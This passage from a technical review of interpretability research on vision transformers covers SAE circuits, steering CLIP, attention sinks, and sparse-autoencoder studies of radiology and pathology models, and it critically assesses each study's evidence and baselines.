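(gradient of the class score with respect to d) × (gradient of d with respect to u) × (u − its median)

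The search starts in the last layer with the k units that matter most to the class score. It then moves back one layer at a time, choosing the k units in each layer with the strongest connections to those already selected. The method averages each unit over all patches to keep the circuit readable.

The table gives faithfulness in percent, averaged over circuits of different sizes. A circuit scores 100 if it restores the full model's class score and 0 if it does no better than a model in which every unit has its median value.

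| Circuit | Supervised ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random SAE units | 30.2 | 27.5 | 27.0 |
| Selected SAE units, ordinary gradients | 74.2 | 64.1 | 52.2 |
| Selected SAE units, corrected gradients | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 |
| Selected neurons, corrected gradients | 61.4 | 42.8 | 32.4 |

Gradients in ViTs are noisy, so the correction adjusts them as they pass backwards through the network. It raised faithfulness by 30 points for CLIP. Noisy gradients may also explain why EAP did so badly in the Vi-CD comparison. If so, the fast search methods from language models need adapting before they can show whether a vision model has small circuits.

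The paper also tested whether the circuits are necessary by removing them from the model. This destroyed almost all of the class score, but removing random SAE units did the same in 78–90% of cases, so the test provides little evidence about whether the search found the right circuits.

The circuits are easy to follow. In the circuit for a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, units for green dominate up to layer 5, then a unit for round shapes appears in layer 6, one for round fruit in layer 8, and one specific to Granny Smiths in layer 9. Another circuit builds a curve detector out of line detectors, much as InceptionV1 does. But the connections skip the attention heads, so the diagrams do not show how the model combines information from different patches. One circuit, for a unit that responds to the left side of objects, also includes a node for the SAE's reconstruction error, which nobody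 can label.

The most practical result was a way to reduce a model's reliance on spurious correlations. ImageNet photographs of freight cars often show graffiti, and the circuit for one such photograph contained units for graffiti, containers and wheels. For each of seven classes with known spurious correlations, the researchers examined the circuit of a single image and removed the spurious unit from the model. The model became better at scoring real examples of a class above images that contained only the spurious feature. Its average on this measure, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while ImageNet accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. A method that analyses all the training images of each class reached 0.917.

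A unit found in one photograph had the predicted effect on other photographs, which is good evidence that the label "graffiti" describes something the model uses. However, the researchers knew which spurious feature to look for. Removing the container unit instead of the graffiti unit would show how much of the improvement depended on choosing the right unit.

### What activates a unit, and what the unit changes

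Labels like "graffiti" usually come from the patches where a unit is most active, but in a ViT other parts of the image may cause that activation. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* describes a CLIP unit that was most active on a patch of floor. Tracing the activation back to the input showed that spilled pills elsewhere in the picture caused it, but only when a frowning face was also present. The researchers labelled the unit "despair".

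In a manual inspection of the first 100 units in each layer of a large CLIP model, mismatches between a unit's most active patches and the causes of its activity were rare before layer 9 and peaked at about 14% in layer 22. So most units are active near their causes, but the exceptions include some of the most abstract units, such as those for "three" and "knight in armour".

These tests trace the path from the image to the unit. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, studied the path from the unit to the model's output. They set a unit to a high value on every patch and recorded how CLIP's probabilities for 5,000 words changed. Their steerability score is

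S = average over images of the sum, over all words, of (probability after − probability before)²

S is close to 1 if the unit moves nearly all the probability onto one word, and about 1/n if it spreads the probability evenly over n words. The researchers called a unit steerable if S was above 0.10, which corresponds to an even spread over about ten words or fewer.

In the last layer, 1,322 of the 12,000 tested units (11%) were steerable. About 100 were almost perfectly steerable, including one for "dragon". A unit for "apache" spread its effect over words related to helicopters. The remaining units may have no effect on their own, or may represent things missing from the word list.

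The score does not check whether the words match the images that activate the unit. The intervention was also so strong that increasing it further changed nothing, which suggests that the added direction had largely replaced the image's own content. Almost any direction lies closer to some words than to others, so random directions might also pass. Testing random directions would show how far 11% exceeds chance.

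Ordinary neurons are the closest comparison for the SAE units, but the paper is inconsistent about how many of them are steerable. Its abstract gives similar steerable shares for neurons and SAE units, while a later passage says steerable neurons are far rarer. Joseph and colleagues stress that a quarter of the SAE units gave access to about 550 words, while a quarter of the neurons gave access to only about 50. But that quarter of the SAE contains some 12,000 units, compared with 192 neurons. Per element, the neurons gave access to about six times as many words, so the SAE's advantage comes from having more units.

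Removing units is a less extreme intervention, and Joseph and colleagues tried it on three practical problems. Removing units for blond hair helped CLIP recognise the gender of people in photographs, raising accuracy for the hardest group from 77.8% to 81.1%. Removing neurons instead barely helped. The published percentages fit a group of 180 people, so the gain would be only six more correct answers, and the researchers report the best of several SAEs. On birds photographed against misleading backgrounds, accuracy for the hardest group rose from 22.4% to 24.6%.

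The clearest benefit was again for written text. Removing 495 of 49,152 SAE units raised accuracy on three sets of attacked images from 66%, 63% and 54% to 72%, 67% and 79%, and lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points. An earlier defence that changes only the text prompt reached 73%, 66% and 83%, so the SAE method was better only on the second set. Combining the two gave the best or joint-best result on all three.

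Later work extends these findings but also shows that an intervention can change a label as intended and still disturb the rest of the representation. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) used SAEs to adjust CLIP's class token and improved its accuracy on three datasets, with smaller gains for a larger model. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) steered an image generator that works from CLIP's vectors, and ordinary SAE units tended to produce noisy pictures.

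### Attention sinks and register tokens

Language models direct much of their attention to a few tokens that carry little meaning, usually at the beginning of the text. These attention sinks also have massive activations, a few values far larger than the rest. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that the massive activations arise at one layer and the sinks appear in the layers after it.

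Similarly, some patch tokens in ViTs have a far greater norm, or length, than the others and attract a lot of attention. According to *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, they tend to be patches with redundant content, such as plain background. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) trained DINOv2 with four spare tokens called registers. The high-norm outliers disappeared from the patch tokens and appeared in the registers instead.

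Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced how the outliers arise. In OpenCLIP, they appear after the MLP of layer 6, and the class token starts to focus on them immediately afterwards, in the same order as in language models. Fewer than ten neurons in that MLP were consistently very active on the outlier patches.

The researchers then copied the highest activation of each of these neurons to a patch of their choice and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The high norm and the attention moved to the chosen patch, and the researchers could arrange outliers in the shape of a heart. Doing the same with random neurons had little effect. OpenCLIP's accuracy depends on the outliers being present, but not on where they are. It stayed the same when the researchers moved the outliers to an extra, untrained token outside the image, but fell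 by about 20% on ImageNet when they set the neurons to zero everywhere.

Moving outliers is a third way to counter written text. Placing outliers on the patches that contained the writing reduced the success rate of attacks on CLIP from 50.5% to 7.5%, almost the same as covering the text in the image (7.6%). Circuit edges, SAE units and these neurons all give some control over the same error, so correcting an error does not prove that a method has found the only mechanism behind it.

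The 2023 work interpreted outliers as a memory for information about the whole image. Jiang and colleagues' probes partly support this. A linear classifier reading only an outlier token in DINOv2 identified the ImageNet class 84.5% of the time, compared with 73.3% for an ordinary central patch. But a probe cannot show that the model uses this information.

*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested what attention sinks do. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing to contribute must still attend to something. If it puts 95% of its attention on a sink token whose value vector is zero, it adds almost nothing to the residual stream. If the sink's value vector is large, the head adds nearly the same vector to every token. The attention maps look identical in both cases.

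DINOv2 contains both kinds of sink. For sinks with small value vectors, setting those vectors to zero hardly changed the model's final patch tokens, while replacing them with ordinary value vectors changed the tokens a lot. For the other kind, setting the value vector to zero had a large effect, but replacing it with the sink's value vector from a different image had a much smaller effect. Most of what these sinks send to the other patches is therefore the same for every image, which is evidence against the idea that they act as a memory for the current image. The outlier token may still hold information about the image without passing much of it on through these heads.

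In a DINOv2 model trained with registers, the registers themselves still became sinks of both kinds. In models that combine vision and language, image tokens can also act as sinks. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) found that when researchers removed such a sink, most of its attention moved to the sink in the text, and the model's answers stayed nearly the same.

It is less certain how common outliers are across ViTs, partly because papers define them differently. Jiang and colleagues used a fixed norm threshold. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) counted the top 2% of tokens in each model as outliers, so every model has outliers by that definition, even one whose norms are all similar.

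### Induction heads

There seem to be no published tests of induction heads in image models, although the mechanism is among the best understood in language models. Suppose a text contains A followed by B, and later A again. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes how a model predicts that B comes next in two steps. First, a head in one layer attends from B to the token before it and records at B's position that A came before. Then a head in a later layer attends from the second A to the position with that record and predicts B.

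Researchers detect induction heads by giving the model a repeated sequence of random tokens, as *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) does. Because the tokens are random, a head can find the right one only by using the repetition. Removing the heads then shows whether the model's in-context learning depends on them.

This test does not transfer directly to a standard ViT, which does not predict a next patch and rarely sees exactly the same patch twice. Its training may not favor the mechanism. The test better suits models that generate images one discrete token at a time, since researchers could give them a repeated random sequence of image tokens. Researchers could also show a masked autoencoder a repeating pattern with some patches hidden, and check whether its heads attend to the patches next to a matching patch elsewhere.

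An induction mechanism needs a positional head and a content-matching head that uses its output. ViTs have heads of roughly both kinds. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) split each token's activation into a part that depends on its position and a part that depends on the image, then measured which parts determine attention. In a supervised ViT and DINOv2, some heads matched content with content, some matched position with position, and others combined the two. This does not show that the two kinds of head work together, and Vi-CD's shared input node would hide that connection.

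### Methods, circuits and algorithms

Activation patching works in vision transformers once researchers have suitable corrupted images, and it finds small circuits that are enough to recognise an object. This replicates the search method and the general finding from language models that a small circuit can be enough for a task, but not a particular algorithm, because researchers cannot tell what each component computes from a list of 200 edges.

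Attention sinks come closest to a mechanism shared by language models and vision transformers. In both, very large activations appear at certain tokens before attention concentrates on them. In the ViT experiments, changing a few neurons moved both the activations and the attention. But a sink lets a head do nothing or add a constant, so it explains little about how a model recognises anything.

Researchers could test the SAE circuits as an account of recognition. If the Granny Smith circuit is right, recolouring the apple red should switch off the units for green and weaken the unit for Granny Smiths, but leave the unit for round fruit active. Restoring only the green units' activations should then bring back the Granny Smith classification.

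## Sparse autoencoders trained on radiology and pathology models

Medical images allow some tests that photographs do not. Radiologists and pathologists share a detailed visual vocabulary, and many medical images come with written reports, organ outlines or gene measurements that researchers can compare with an SAE's units. The likely confounders are also well known, and some are easy to isolate. For example, a laboratory can scan the same tissue slide on two machines to get two images that differ only in the scanner used. This is a cleaner comparison than the generated images that Klotz and colleagues used to change a bird's plumage.

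Medicine lacks varied data, and expert time is expensive. Frontal chest X-rays, for example, all show the same structures from the same angle. Studies of photographs can recruit hundreds of lay people, whereas an early SAE study of chest X-rays had one radiologist read 30 reports. Most radiology teams have therefore used language models to name the units, and often to check the names.

### Trained and untrained models of CT and MRI scans

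*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, by Wesp, Holland and colleagues, includes a control that most medical studies lack, a network with random weights. Using 909,873 two-dimensional images from 1,844 CT and MRI scans at ten institutions, the team trained SAEs on the outputs of BiomedParse, a model for biomedical images; DINOv3, a general model; and the control, an untrained copy of BiomedParse. For each model, they tried the same 32 combinations of dictionary size and sparsity, with dictionaries of up to 8,192 units.

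They then trained classifiers to recognise anatomy. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random image with a property higher than a random image without it, so 0.5 is chance. The values for the best SAEs of the two trained models are calculated from percentages in the paper.

| Model | Variance reconstructed (R²) | AUC, original vectors | AUC, SAE units |
|---|---|---|---|
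| BiomedParse | 0.890–0.941 | 0.907 | about 0.82 |
| DINOv3 | 0.649–0.841 | 0.912 | about 0.85 |
| Untrained BiomedParse | 0.587–0.915 | not reported | 0.606–0.651 |

The SAEs reconstructed the untrained network's activations about as well as the trained networks', but the untrained network's units were much less useful for recognising anatomy. Korznikov and colleagues had randomised parts of the SAE in language models and also found that good reconstruction does not mean the units are useful. Here the network itself is random, so the result also shows that the trained models' units reflect something the models learned. The untrained network still scored above chance, probably because a network with random weights preserves simple properties of the image, such as the body's outline and brightness.

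Wesp and colleagues also report that ten units recover 87.8% of BiomedParse's performance and 82.4% of DINOv3's. These percentages are inflated because random guessing, which has an AUC of 0.5, already achieves 55% of an AUC of 0.907. Measured as improvement over chance, ten units recover about 73% and 61%, respectively.

### Scoring a unit by the organs in its images

To compare units, the team used the organ labels that come with the scans. They took the ten images that most activate a unit and calculated

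M = C × S

The coherence C is the average Jaccard similarity between the sets of organs in two images, over all 45 pairs. The specificity S is 1 − H/log 121, where H is the entropy of the organ counts and 121 is the number of organ labels. S is high if a few organs account for most of the labels.

Suppose all ten images show the liver and eight of them also show the right kidney. In 29 pairs the two images show the same organs, so their similarity is 1. In the other 16 pairs, one image shows both organs and the other only the liver, so their similarity is 0.5. C is therefore (29 + 8)/45 = 0.82. The images have 18 organ labels, ten for the liver and eight for the kidney, which gives H = 0.69 and S = 1 − 0.69/4.80 = 0.86. The unit's score is 0.82 × 0.86 = 0.70.

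Suppose another unit's images all show the same twelve organs, because the unit responds to one level of the abdomen. C is 1, but S is only 0.48, so the unit scores lower than the first even though it is perfectly consistent. A unit that responds to MRI scans would score lower still, since its images could show any part of the body. The score measures how closely a unit follows one or two organs, so a unit with a single meaning can still score low.

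DINOv3 scored between 0.356 and 0.714 across the 32 combinations, BiomedParse between 0.036 and 0.394, and the untrained network between 0.038 and 0.202. The worst BiomedParse dictionaries were no better than those from the untrained network. Each score averages the ten best units in a dictionary, so it gives little information about a typical unit.

The ten images may also come from the same patient. Each scan supplied about 490 images on average, and ten neighbouring slices of one patient would show nearly the same organs. This could affect DINOv3 more than BiomedParse because, in the SAEs the team selected for closer study, units in the last and largest group were active on a median of 152 images for DINOv3 and 1,200 for BiomedParse. Using at most one image per patient would show how much of DINOv3's lead remains.

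Wesp and colleagues conclude that a rich representation matters more for interpretability than medical training. Their evidence only suggests this, because they compared one medical model, BiomedParse, with one general model, DINOv3, and the two also differ in architecture and training task.

MedGemma, a medical model that accepts images and text, wrote a description of each trained model's 100 highest-scoring units, using five images and their metadata for each unit. Given the same images, a second run of MedGemma picked the right description out of five for 83 of DINOv3's units and 70 of BiomedParse's, compared with 20 expected by chance for each model. This shows that the descriptions fit the images they were written from, but not that they predict when the units respond to new images. The team did not run this test on the untrained network, where a unit that responds to bright bone might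 also have received an accurate description.

The units can also be used to search for images. When the researchers compared images by their five most active units, the images they retrieved were almost as similar to the query as those found with the full vectors (0.954 versus 0.976 for BiomedParse, and 0.831 versus 0.895 for DINOv3). These scores would be easier to judge with a baseline for two random scans, since a single BiomedParse unit already gave 0.93. In a test of one written query, for abdominal CT images of an elderly patient, BiomedParse's units retrieved chest images, while DINOv3's retrieved the correct region.

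The study supports the claim that these models have units for organs, imaging methods and planes. It does not test whether they have units for tumours or infections, because the dataset contains only normal anatomy.

### Naming chest X-ray units from reports

Chest X-ray datasets do contain disease, and they come with reports. Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues (2024), in *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features*, used both to build a system called SAE-Rad that writes reports from SAE units:

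1. Train an SAE with 49,152 units on the class tokens of Rad-DINO, a vision transformer for X-rays.
2. For each unit, collect the radiologists' reports on the images that activate it most, and have the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe what they have in common.
3. For a new X-ray, find the active units and have the language model combine their descriptions into a report.

The data came from MIMIC-CXR, a large collection from one hospital in Boston. The table compares SAE-Rad with CheXagent, a model trained on X-rays and text, and with copying the report of the most similar training image. RadFact measures how far the statements in the generated and original reports support each other. The last column shows agreement on 14 common findings, weighted equally.

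| System | RadFact F1 | F1 over 14 findings |
|---|---|---|
| Report of the most similar image | 30.0 | 25.5 |
| CheXagent | 36.9 | 22.5 |
| SAE-Rad | 37.2 | 34.3 |
| MAIRA-2 | 50.4 | 41.6 |

SAE-Rad did clearly better than copying the report from a similar image, so its described units carry diagnostic information that overall similarity misses. Halving or doubling the dictionary size made the generated reports worse. Abdulaal and colleagues suggest that the broad units in a smaller dictionary lose detail, while the very fine units in a larger one may be hard to describe because radiologists' reports do not mention what distinguishes them.

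They also call the system "verifiably faithful" to the image model, which goes too far. A name taken from reports reflects everything radiologists wrote about those patients, including findings the unit does not respond to. A unit that responds to chest tubes could therefore get the label "collapsed lung", and the scores would not reveal the error unless the test included untreated patients or a hospital with different practices.

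In one experiment, the researchers trained an image generator to draw X-rays from Rad-DINO's class tokens, then changed single units. Changing the pacemaker unit could add or remove a pacemaker in the generated X-ray, and changing another could enlarge or shrink the heart. These examples cover only two of the 49,152 units, but they test whether their labels match what the units represent in the image, which the reports cannot test.

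### Units in a model that writes reports

MAIRA-2, the strongest system in the table, combines an X-ray encoder with a 7-billion-parameter language model. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, by Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues, trained an SAE on the middle of the language model, also using MIMIC-CXR. It scored nearly every unit, while most SAE studies score only a selection.

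GPT-4o described each of 16,299 units from examples, then used the description to predict whether the unit would be active on other examples. Only 288 of the 16,384 units (1.8%) had an F1 above 0.75, and 7,500 (46%) were below 0.5. Bouzid and colleagues treat 0.5 as the score for guessing. But if half the examples are positive, answering "active" every time gives an F1 of 0.67, so even 0.75 is not a very demanding threshold. Bouzid and colleagues also found that GPT-4o's descriptions tended to be too general, the kind of error this scoring penalizes least.

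The low share does not mean that MAIRA-2 lacks medical concepts. The researchers doubted that GPT-4o could read X-rays and gave it only text, so it could not have described a unit for a purely visual pattern. Most of the SAE's training data were also text, because the team kept only one of the 1,369 tokens for each image. That left about 219 vectors per study, at most three of them from images. Some of the clearest units were for the placement or removal of chest tubes (F1 of 0.96), a twisted or calcified aorta (0.89) and the use of the word "however" (0.93). These units are better evidence of how the model represents radiological language than of how it represents X-rays.

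The team then added units' directions to the activations at every token and compared the new reports with the originals on 7,906 studies. A language model judged whether the intended subject had changed and whether anything else had. The results were mixed:

- The best unit changed only the intended subject in 11.3% of reports.
- The unit for pleural effusion, fluid around the lungs, changed both the intended subject and something else in 27.4% of reports.
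- In about 35% of cases across all units, nothing changed.

Some side effects would be dangerous in practice. For one patient, strengthening a unit for "notification of findings by telephone" made the model report a collapsed lung and new fluid, but the model did not mention a telephone call.

Units that worked well when added also worked well when subtracted (correlation of 0.90). Bouzid and colleagues take this as a sign that the features are roughly linear. However, some subjects come up in nearly every report, so almost any disturbance might change what the model writes about them. Adding random directions of the same length would distinguish between the two explanations. The test itself causes part of the failure, because a report that already describes fluid around both lungs should not change when the unit for fluid is strengthened.

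According to the same paper, researchers who steered general language models with SAE units also had many failures, so MAIRA-2's mixed results match earlier findings on text. Tissue images seem to pose a similar problem. *SCALE* (Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues, 2026) used an SAE trained on 141.1 million pieces of tissue to get directions for editing images, and steering a single unit often caused unintended changes or visible artefacts.

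### Comparing units with gene activity

Pathology models analyze microscope images of thin, stained tissue slices. SAE research on them also began in 2024, when a study by the company PathAI linked units to biological structures and to technical variation. A later version, *Evaluating the Utility of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting a Pathology Foundation Model* (2025), linked units to counts of different types of cells and did not find the same link in a model trained on ordinary photographs.

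*A Gene Informed Benchmark for BioScoring of Pathology Foundation Models* (Vilars, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) extended this comparison to eight pathology models and three general ones, CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3. The reference was gene activity, measured with spatial transcriptomics, which records where in a tissue section each gene is active. For example, the activity of three genes typical of plasma cells can be used to map where those cells are. The team made such maps for 52 cell types in 27 sections from 13 organs.

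They trained an SAE for each model on 1.29 million image patches. Larger models have larger dictionaries and so more chances of a lucky match, so the team merged the units of each SAE into 3,000 groups. For each cell type s they chose the group g with the highest value of

Q = ρ − 3U

where ρ is the correlation between the group's activity and the map of the cell type, and U is a penalty for also following other cell types. Suppose a group has a correlation of 0.50 with plasma cells, whose own map has a correlation of 0.40 with that of T cells. A group that followed only plasma cells should then have a correlation of 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20 with T cells. If it is actually 0.35, the excess is 0.15. U is the square root of the average squared excess over all other cell types, with negative values set to zero. If T cells are the only excess among 25 other types, U is 0.03 and Q is 0.41.

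Every pathology model had a higher average score across cell types (0.299–0.371) than every general model (0.214–0.232). The SAE's size and sparsity barely affected the ranking. Across five training seeds, the three general models always ranked last, and only the order of the top six pathology models changed. A ranking of models can therefore be stable across seeds even though Paulo and Belrose found that individual SAE units vary.

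The pathology models' advantage varied by cell type. For the hormone-producing cells of the pancreas, the average correlation was 0.57 in pathology models and 0.09 in general ones. Both kinds of model did well for T cells, fat cells and ovarian cancer cells. Neither had a usable group for mast cells. Vilars and colleagues suggest that many immune cells are too small and scattered to affect a patch's vector much.

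Supervised linear probes ranked the models in nearly the same order but correlated more strongly with the cell types, averaging 0.33–0.54 compared with 0.21–0.37 for the SAE groups. This matches the finding from language models and photographs that probes detect known concepts better than SAEs. However, SAEs can assess cell types that appear in only one section, whereas a probe needs a second section for testing.

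The comparison does not include an untrained network. Choosing the best of 3,000 groups on the same sections used for scoring will produce some positive scores whatever the model has learned, so the general models' scores of 0.21–0.23 may partly result from this selection.

On CT and MRI, DINOv3 had the more organ-specific units, but here it scored below all eight specialised models. The tasks may explain the difference. Organs in a CT slice are large and have distinct shapes, so a model trained on photographs should handle them well, while cell types differ in small details that photographs do not contain. Whether medical training produces better units therefore probably depends on the concept, though the studies also used different scores and the CT study included only one biomedical model.

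### Units named after cancer patterns

*Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis, 2026) starts with feature names taken from pathologists. Gleason grading classifies prostate cancer by the arrangement of its glands. Pattern 3 has separate, well-formed glands. Pattern 4 includes fused glands and sieve-like (cribriform) glands. Pattern 5 includes cords and solid groups of cells, and dead tissue inside glands (comedonecrosis).

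The team trained an SAE with 2,048 units on UNI2-h, a pathology model, using 4,048 biopsy slides. They then continued training on 812 small tissue samples, called cores, on which three pathologists had each outlined the patterns. A set of learned switches selected the units that best predicted each outlined pattern, and 69 units received names. To map a pattern, the team added up the activations of its units at each location.

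The table shows how well each map agreed with outlines drawn by pathologists whose work had not influenced that map. The last column counts the units that responded more to the pattern they were named after than to any other pattern.

| Pattern | Units | AUC | Range over seven training runs | Units specific to the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-formed glands | 16 | 0.921 | 0.919–0.924 | 16 |
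| Cribriform glands | 24 | 0.899 | 0.898–0.900 | 20 |
| Poorly formed and fused glands | 17 | 0.759 | 0.759–0.763 | 10 |
| Cords | 15 | 0.949 | 0.947–0.950 | 14 |
| Solid groups | 12 | 0.943 | 0.938–0.946 | 3 |
| Comedonecrosis | 5 | 0.719 | 0.719–0.860 | 1 |

Three of the seven runs started from independently trained SAEs, so most maps do not depend on one particular dictionary. But the same outlines guided every run, which should produce similar maps even if the individual units differ. The names "solid groups" and "comedonecrosis" are also imprecise, because the sets they label share most of their units with the "cords" set.

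The study shows, much as a probe would, that UNI2-h holds information about cribriform glands in a form that a few dozen sparse units can express. It does not show that an ordinary SAE, trained without labels, would have found these glands, because the outlines changed the SAE's encoder and decoder.

A separate network took all 2,048 units as input and graded the tissue. When the researchers set the units for pattern 3 to zero, the network assigned pattern 3 to 97.6% fewer locations. Doing the same for patterns 5 and 4 reduced their counts by 89.9% and 48.7%. Removing random sets of unnamed units, matched for number and how often they were active, changed the counts by between −15% and +31%. The random sets probably had weaker activations, though, since the named units make up 3.4% of the dictionary but account for 42% of the total activation in tumours. Removing the units for well-formed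 glands provides more convincing evidence. It raised the count for pattern 4 by 52%, and a mere loss of signal should not push tissue into a higher grade. All these tests concern the grading network, which the team trained on the units, and do not test computation inside UNI2-h.

### New hospitals and new scanners

The Gleason study also has the most thorough tests of transfer. Without retraining, the cribriform map detected cribriform glands in biopsies from another hospital with an AUC of 0.849, compared with 0.822 for a conventional network trained on the same outlines. The test set had only 21 patients, and the 95% interval for the map's AUC was 0.723 to 0.984, so it is safest to conclude that the map transferred about as well as the network.

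To test the effect of different scanners, the team used 323 biopsies that a third group had scanned on Leica, Grundium and Hamamatsu machines. They measured agreement with pathologists by weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Agreement with the two pathologists who graded most of the slides was 0.812 and 0.795 on Grundium scans, but 0.660 and 0.634 on Hamamatsu scans of the same tissue. A network that took UNI2-h's vectors directly as input also lost accuracy on the Hamamatsu scans, in more of the comparisons than the SAE-based model did, which suggests that the problem begins in UNI2-h, not the SAE.

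Reconstruction error and the number of active units, the usual measures of SAE quality, were almost the same on all three scanners, so they did not reveal the problem. But the named units' share of activation in tumours was lower on Hamamatsu (0.31) than on the other two scanners (0.38), so a hospital could monitor that share when it installs a new scanner.

In *EXPOSE*, Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) tried to remove scanner effects with an SAE. They had 8,141 prostate samples with matching images from two acquisition protocols, ScanA and ScanB. They trained a 3,840-unit SAE on another pathology model, trained a linear classifier to tell the protocols apart, and ranked the SAE's units by the classifier's weights. They then set the units most typical of ScanB to zero and trained a second classifier on ScanA to predict whether the cancer would return within five years. The table shows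 the second classifier's average AUC in percent.

| Input to the classifier | ScanA and ScanB | Four unseen protocols |
|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 68.4 | 61.4 |
| All SAE units | 69.3 | 60.9 |
| 256 units removed | 69.6 | 61.0 |
| 3,500 units removed | 69.2 | 62.2 |

The gains are about one point, and the original vectors remained best on one of the four unseen protocols. The bottom row is also hard to reconcile with the explanation that removing scanner information made the classifier more robust. Units are ranked from most typical of ScanB to most typical of ScanA, so removing the first 3,500 leaves the 340 most typical of ScanA. The unseen protocols have names such as ScanA.thin and ScanA.thick and appear to be variants of ScanA. The classifier may have improved because it kept features suited to these protocols, or because it had fewer inputs and overfitted less.

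There is better evidence that scanner information is partly separate from biology in the SAE. As the researchers removed units typical of ScanB, samples increasingly clustered by whether the cancer had returned instead of by protocol. Removing random units had little effect until about 1,000 were removed. Repeating the relapse predictions with random units removed would test whether this finding also holds for accuracy.

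### What clinicians have checked

The studies differ widely in how much a clinician had to do with the units.

| Study | Source of the units' names | Who or what checked them | Other hospitals or scanners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wesp and colleagues | MedGemma, from images and metadata | MedGemma | Test images from three withheld institutions |
| Abdulaal and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from reports | One radiologist, who read finished reports | None |
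| Bouzid and colleagues | GPT-4o, from text | GPT-4o | None |
| Vilars and colleagues | Marker genes | Gene maps, which a pathologist had reviewed | 13 organs, no separate hospital test |
| Zafeiriou and colleagues | Outlines by three pathologists per core | Outlines by other pathologists | Another hospital and three scanners |
| Witte and colleagues | Weights of two classifiers | The researchers, from example images | Six protocols at one hospital |

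The radiologist in the SAE-Rad study compared reports from three systems, 165 sentences in all. SAE-Rad's reports needed 7% fewer corrections and had almost half the rate of clinically significant errors. This is encouraging for the system but is weak evidence that the descriptions of its units are accurate, because a language model can write a sensible report from descriptions that are partly wrong.

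In *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models*, Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues (2026) built an atlas of SAE concepts and had pathologists interpret a selection of them. In a blinded study reported in *Histoscope*, two pathologists reviewed sets of bowel tissue images from an SAE trained on UNI, a model related to UNI2-h. They judged 82% of the sets to show a single concept. The Histoscope software had already marked units as having a single concept based on how well they matched one diagnostic class. The pathologists agreed with all 50 units it had marked, and also found a single concept in 32 that it had not. Matching one diagnosis is therefore a reliable sign that a unit represents a single concept, but many units that represent a single concept match no single diagnosis.

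The 82% acceptance rate may also mean that the test is easy. Tissue of one type looks similar, so even random directions might often give coherent sets of images. Mixing sets from random directions in with the real ones would have shown how often pathologists accept them. Coherence is also a weaker test than prediction. In the DINOv2 experiment, people could be confident about a unit and still describe it differently from one another, and pathologists may do the same.

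In a stronger test, a pathologist would look at the images that activate a unit and predict where the unit would respond on a new slide, as people did with photographs in the study by Colin and colleagues. The Gleason maps come closest so far, because the pathologists drew their outlines without seeing any units, but the comparison covers only patterns that already had a name.

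## Interventions inside medical imaging models

Steering MAIRA-2 often changed more than the intended subject of a report. Several studies from 2026 tried to find the attention heads or SAE units that cause specific errors in medical models.

### An attention head that favours the corner

Hospitals often stamp text in the corner of an X-ray, such as a patient number or a facility code. A classifier that relies on this text may work well at the hospital that supplied its training data and fail elsewhere. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) searched for the part of a network that implements this shortcut.

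Researchers ran 200 X-rays from a public COVID-19 collection through a ViT-Base trained on everyday photographs. For each of its 144 attention heads, they measured how the class token divided its attention among the 196 patches. On an X-ray with the text "D CLINO" in the top-left corner, head 10 in layer 8 (L8H10) put 34.6% of its attention on one corner patch, 68 times the share each patch would get if attention were uniform. The highest figure for any other head was 12.4%.

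To find out how common this was, they divided the head's average attention to the nine patches in the top-left corner by its average attention to 36 central patches. They called an image spurious if this ratio was above 2, which was true of 123 of the 200 images (62%). The average ratio was 57.5 in the spurious images and 0.77 in the others.

The 34.6% figure is an extreme case. In the spurious images, each corner patch received 1.64% of the attention on average, so the whole corner received about 15%, roughly three times its uniform share. Ratios as high as 57.5 must therefore also reflect how little attention the head places on the lungs.

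It is also uncertain whether the head responds to text. Muhumuza and Kalenzi sorted the images by the head's behaviour, not by whether they contained text. The corners of the spurious images had higher contrast but not significantly more edges, and text should produce both. They call L8H10 both an "annotation-reader" and a "corner-contrast detector", and the second name fits the evidence better.

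The researchers then erased the corner. Covering it with flat grey made the head attend to it even more, so they switched to inpainting, which fills an area with texture like its surroundings. After inpainting, attention to the corner fell in 158 of the 200 images. Attention to the lungs rose to an average of 1.52 times its earlier level in the spurious images and hardly changed in the others (0.99 times).

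This is good evidence that something in the corner draws the head's attention. The difference between the two groups is less informative, because erasing whatever draws attention shifts that attention to other patches, and images selected for high attention to the corner have more to shift. Replacing the text with a meaningless pattern of equal contrast would show whether the head responds specifically to writing.

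L8H10 also favoured the corner in 79% of 200 X-rays from a second collection, NIH ChestX-ray14. The same search found a similar head in two other networks, DeiT-Base (88% of images) and ViT-Large (80%). Such heads may well be common in ViTs, though each search picked out the most unusual head in its network, and the paper does not report how often ordinary heads favour the corner.

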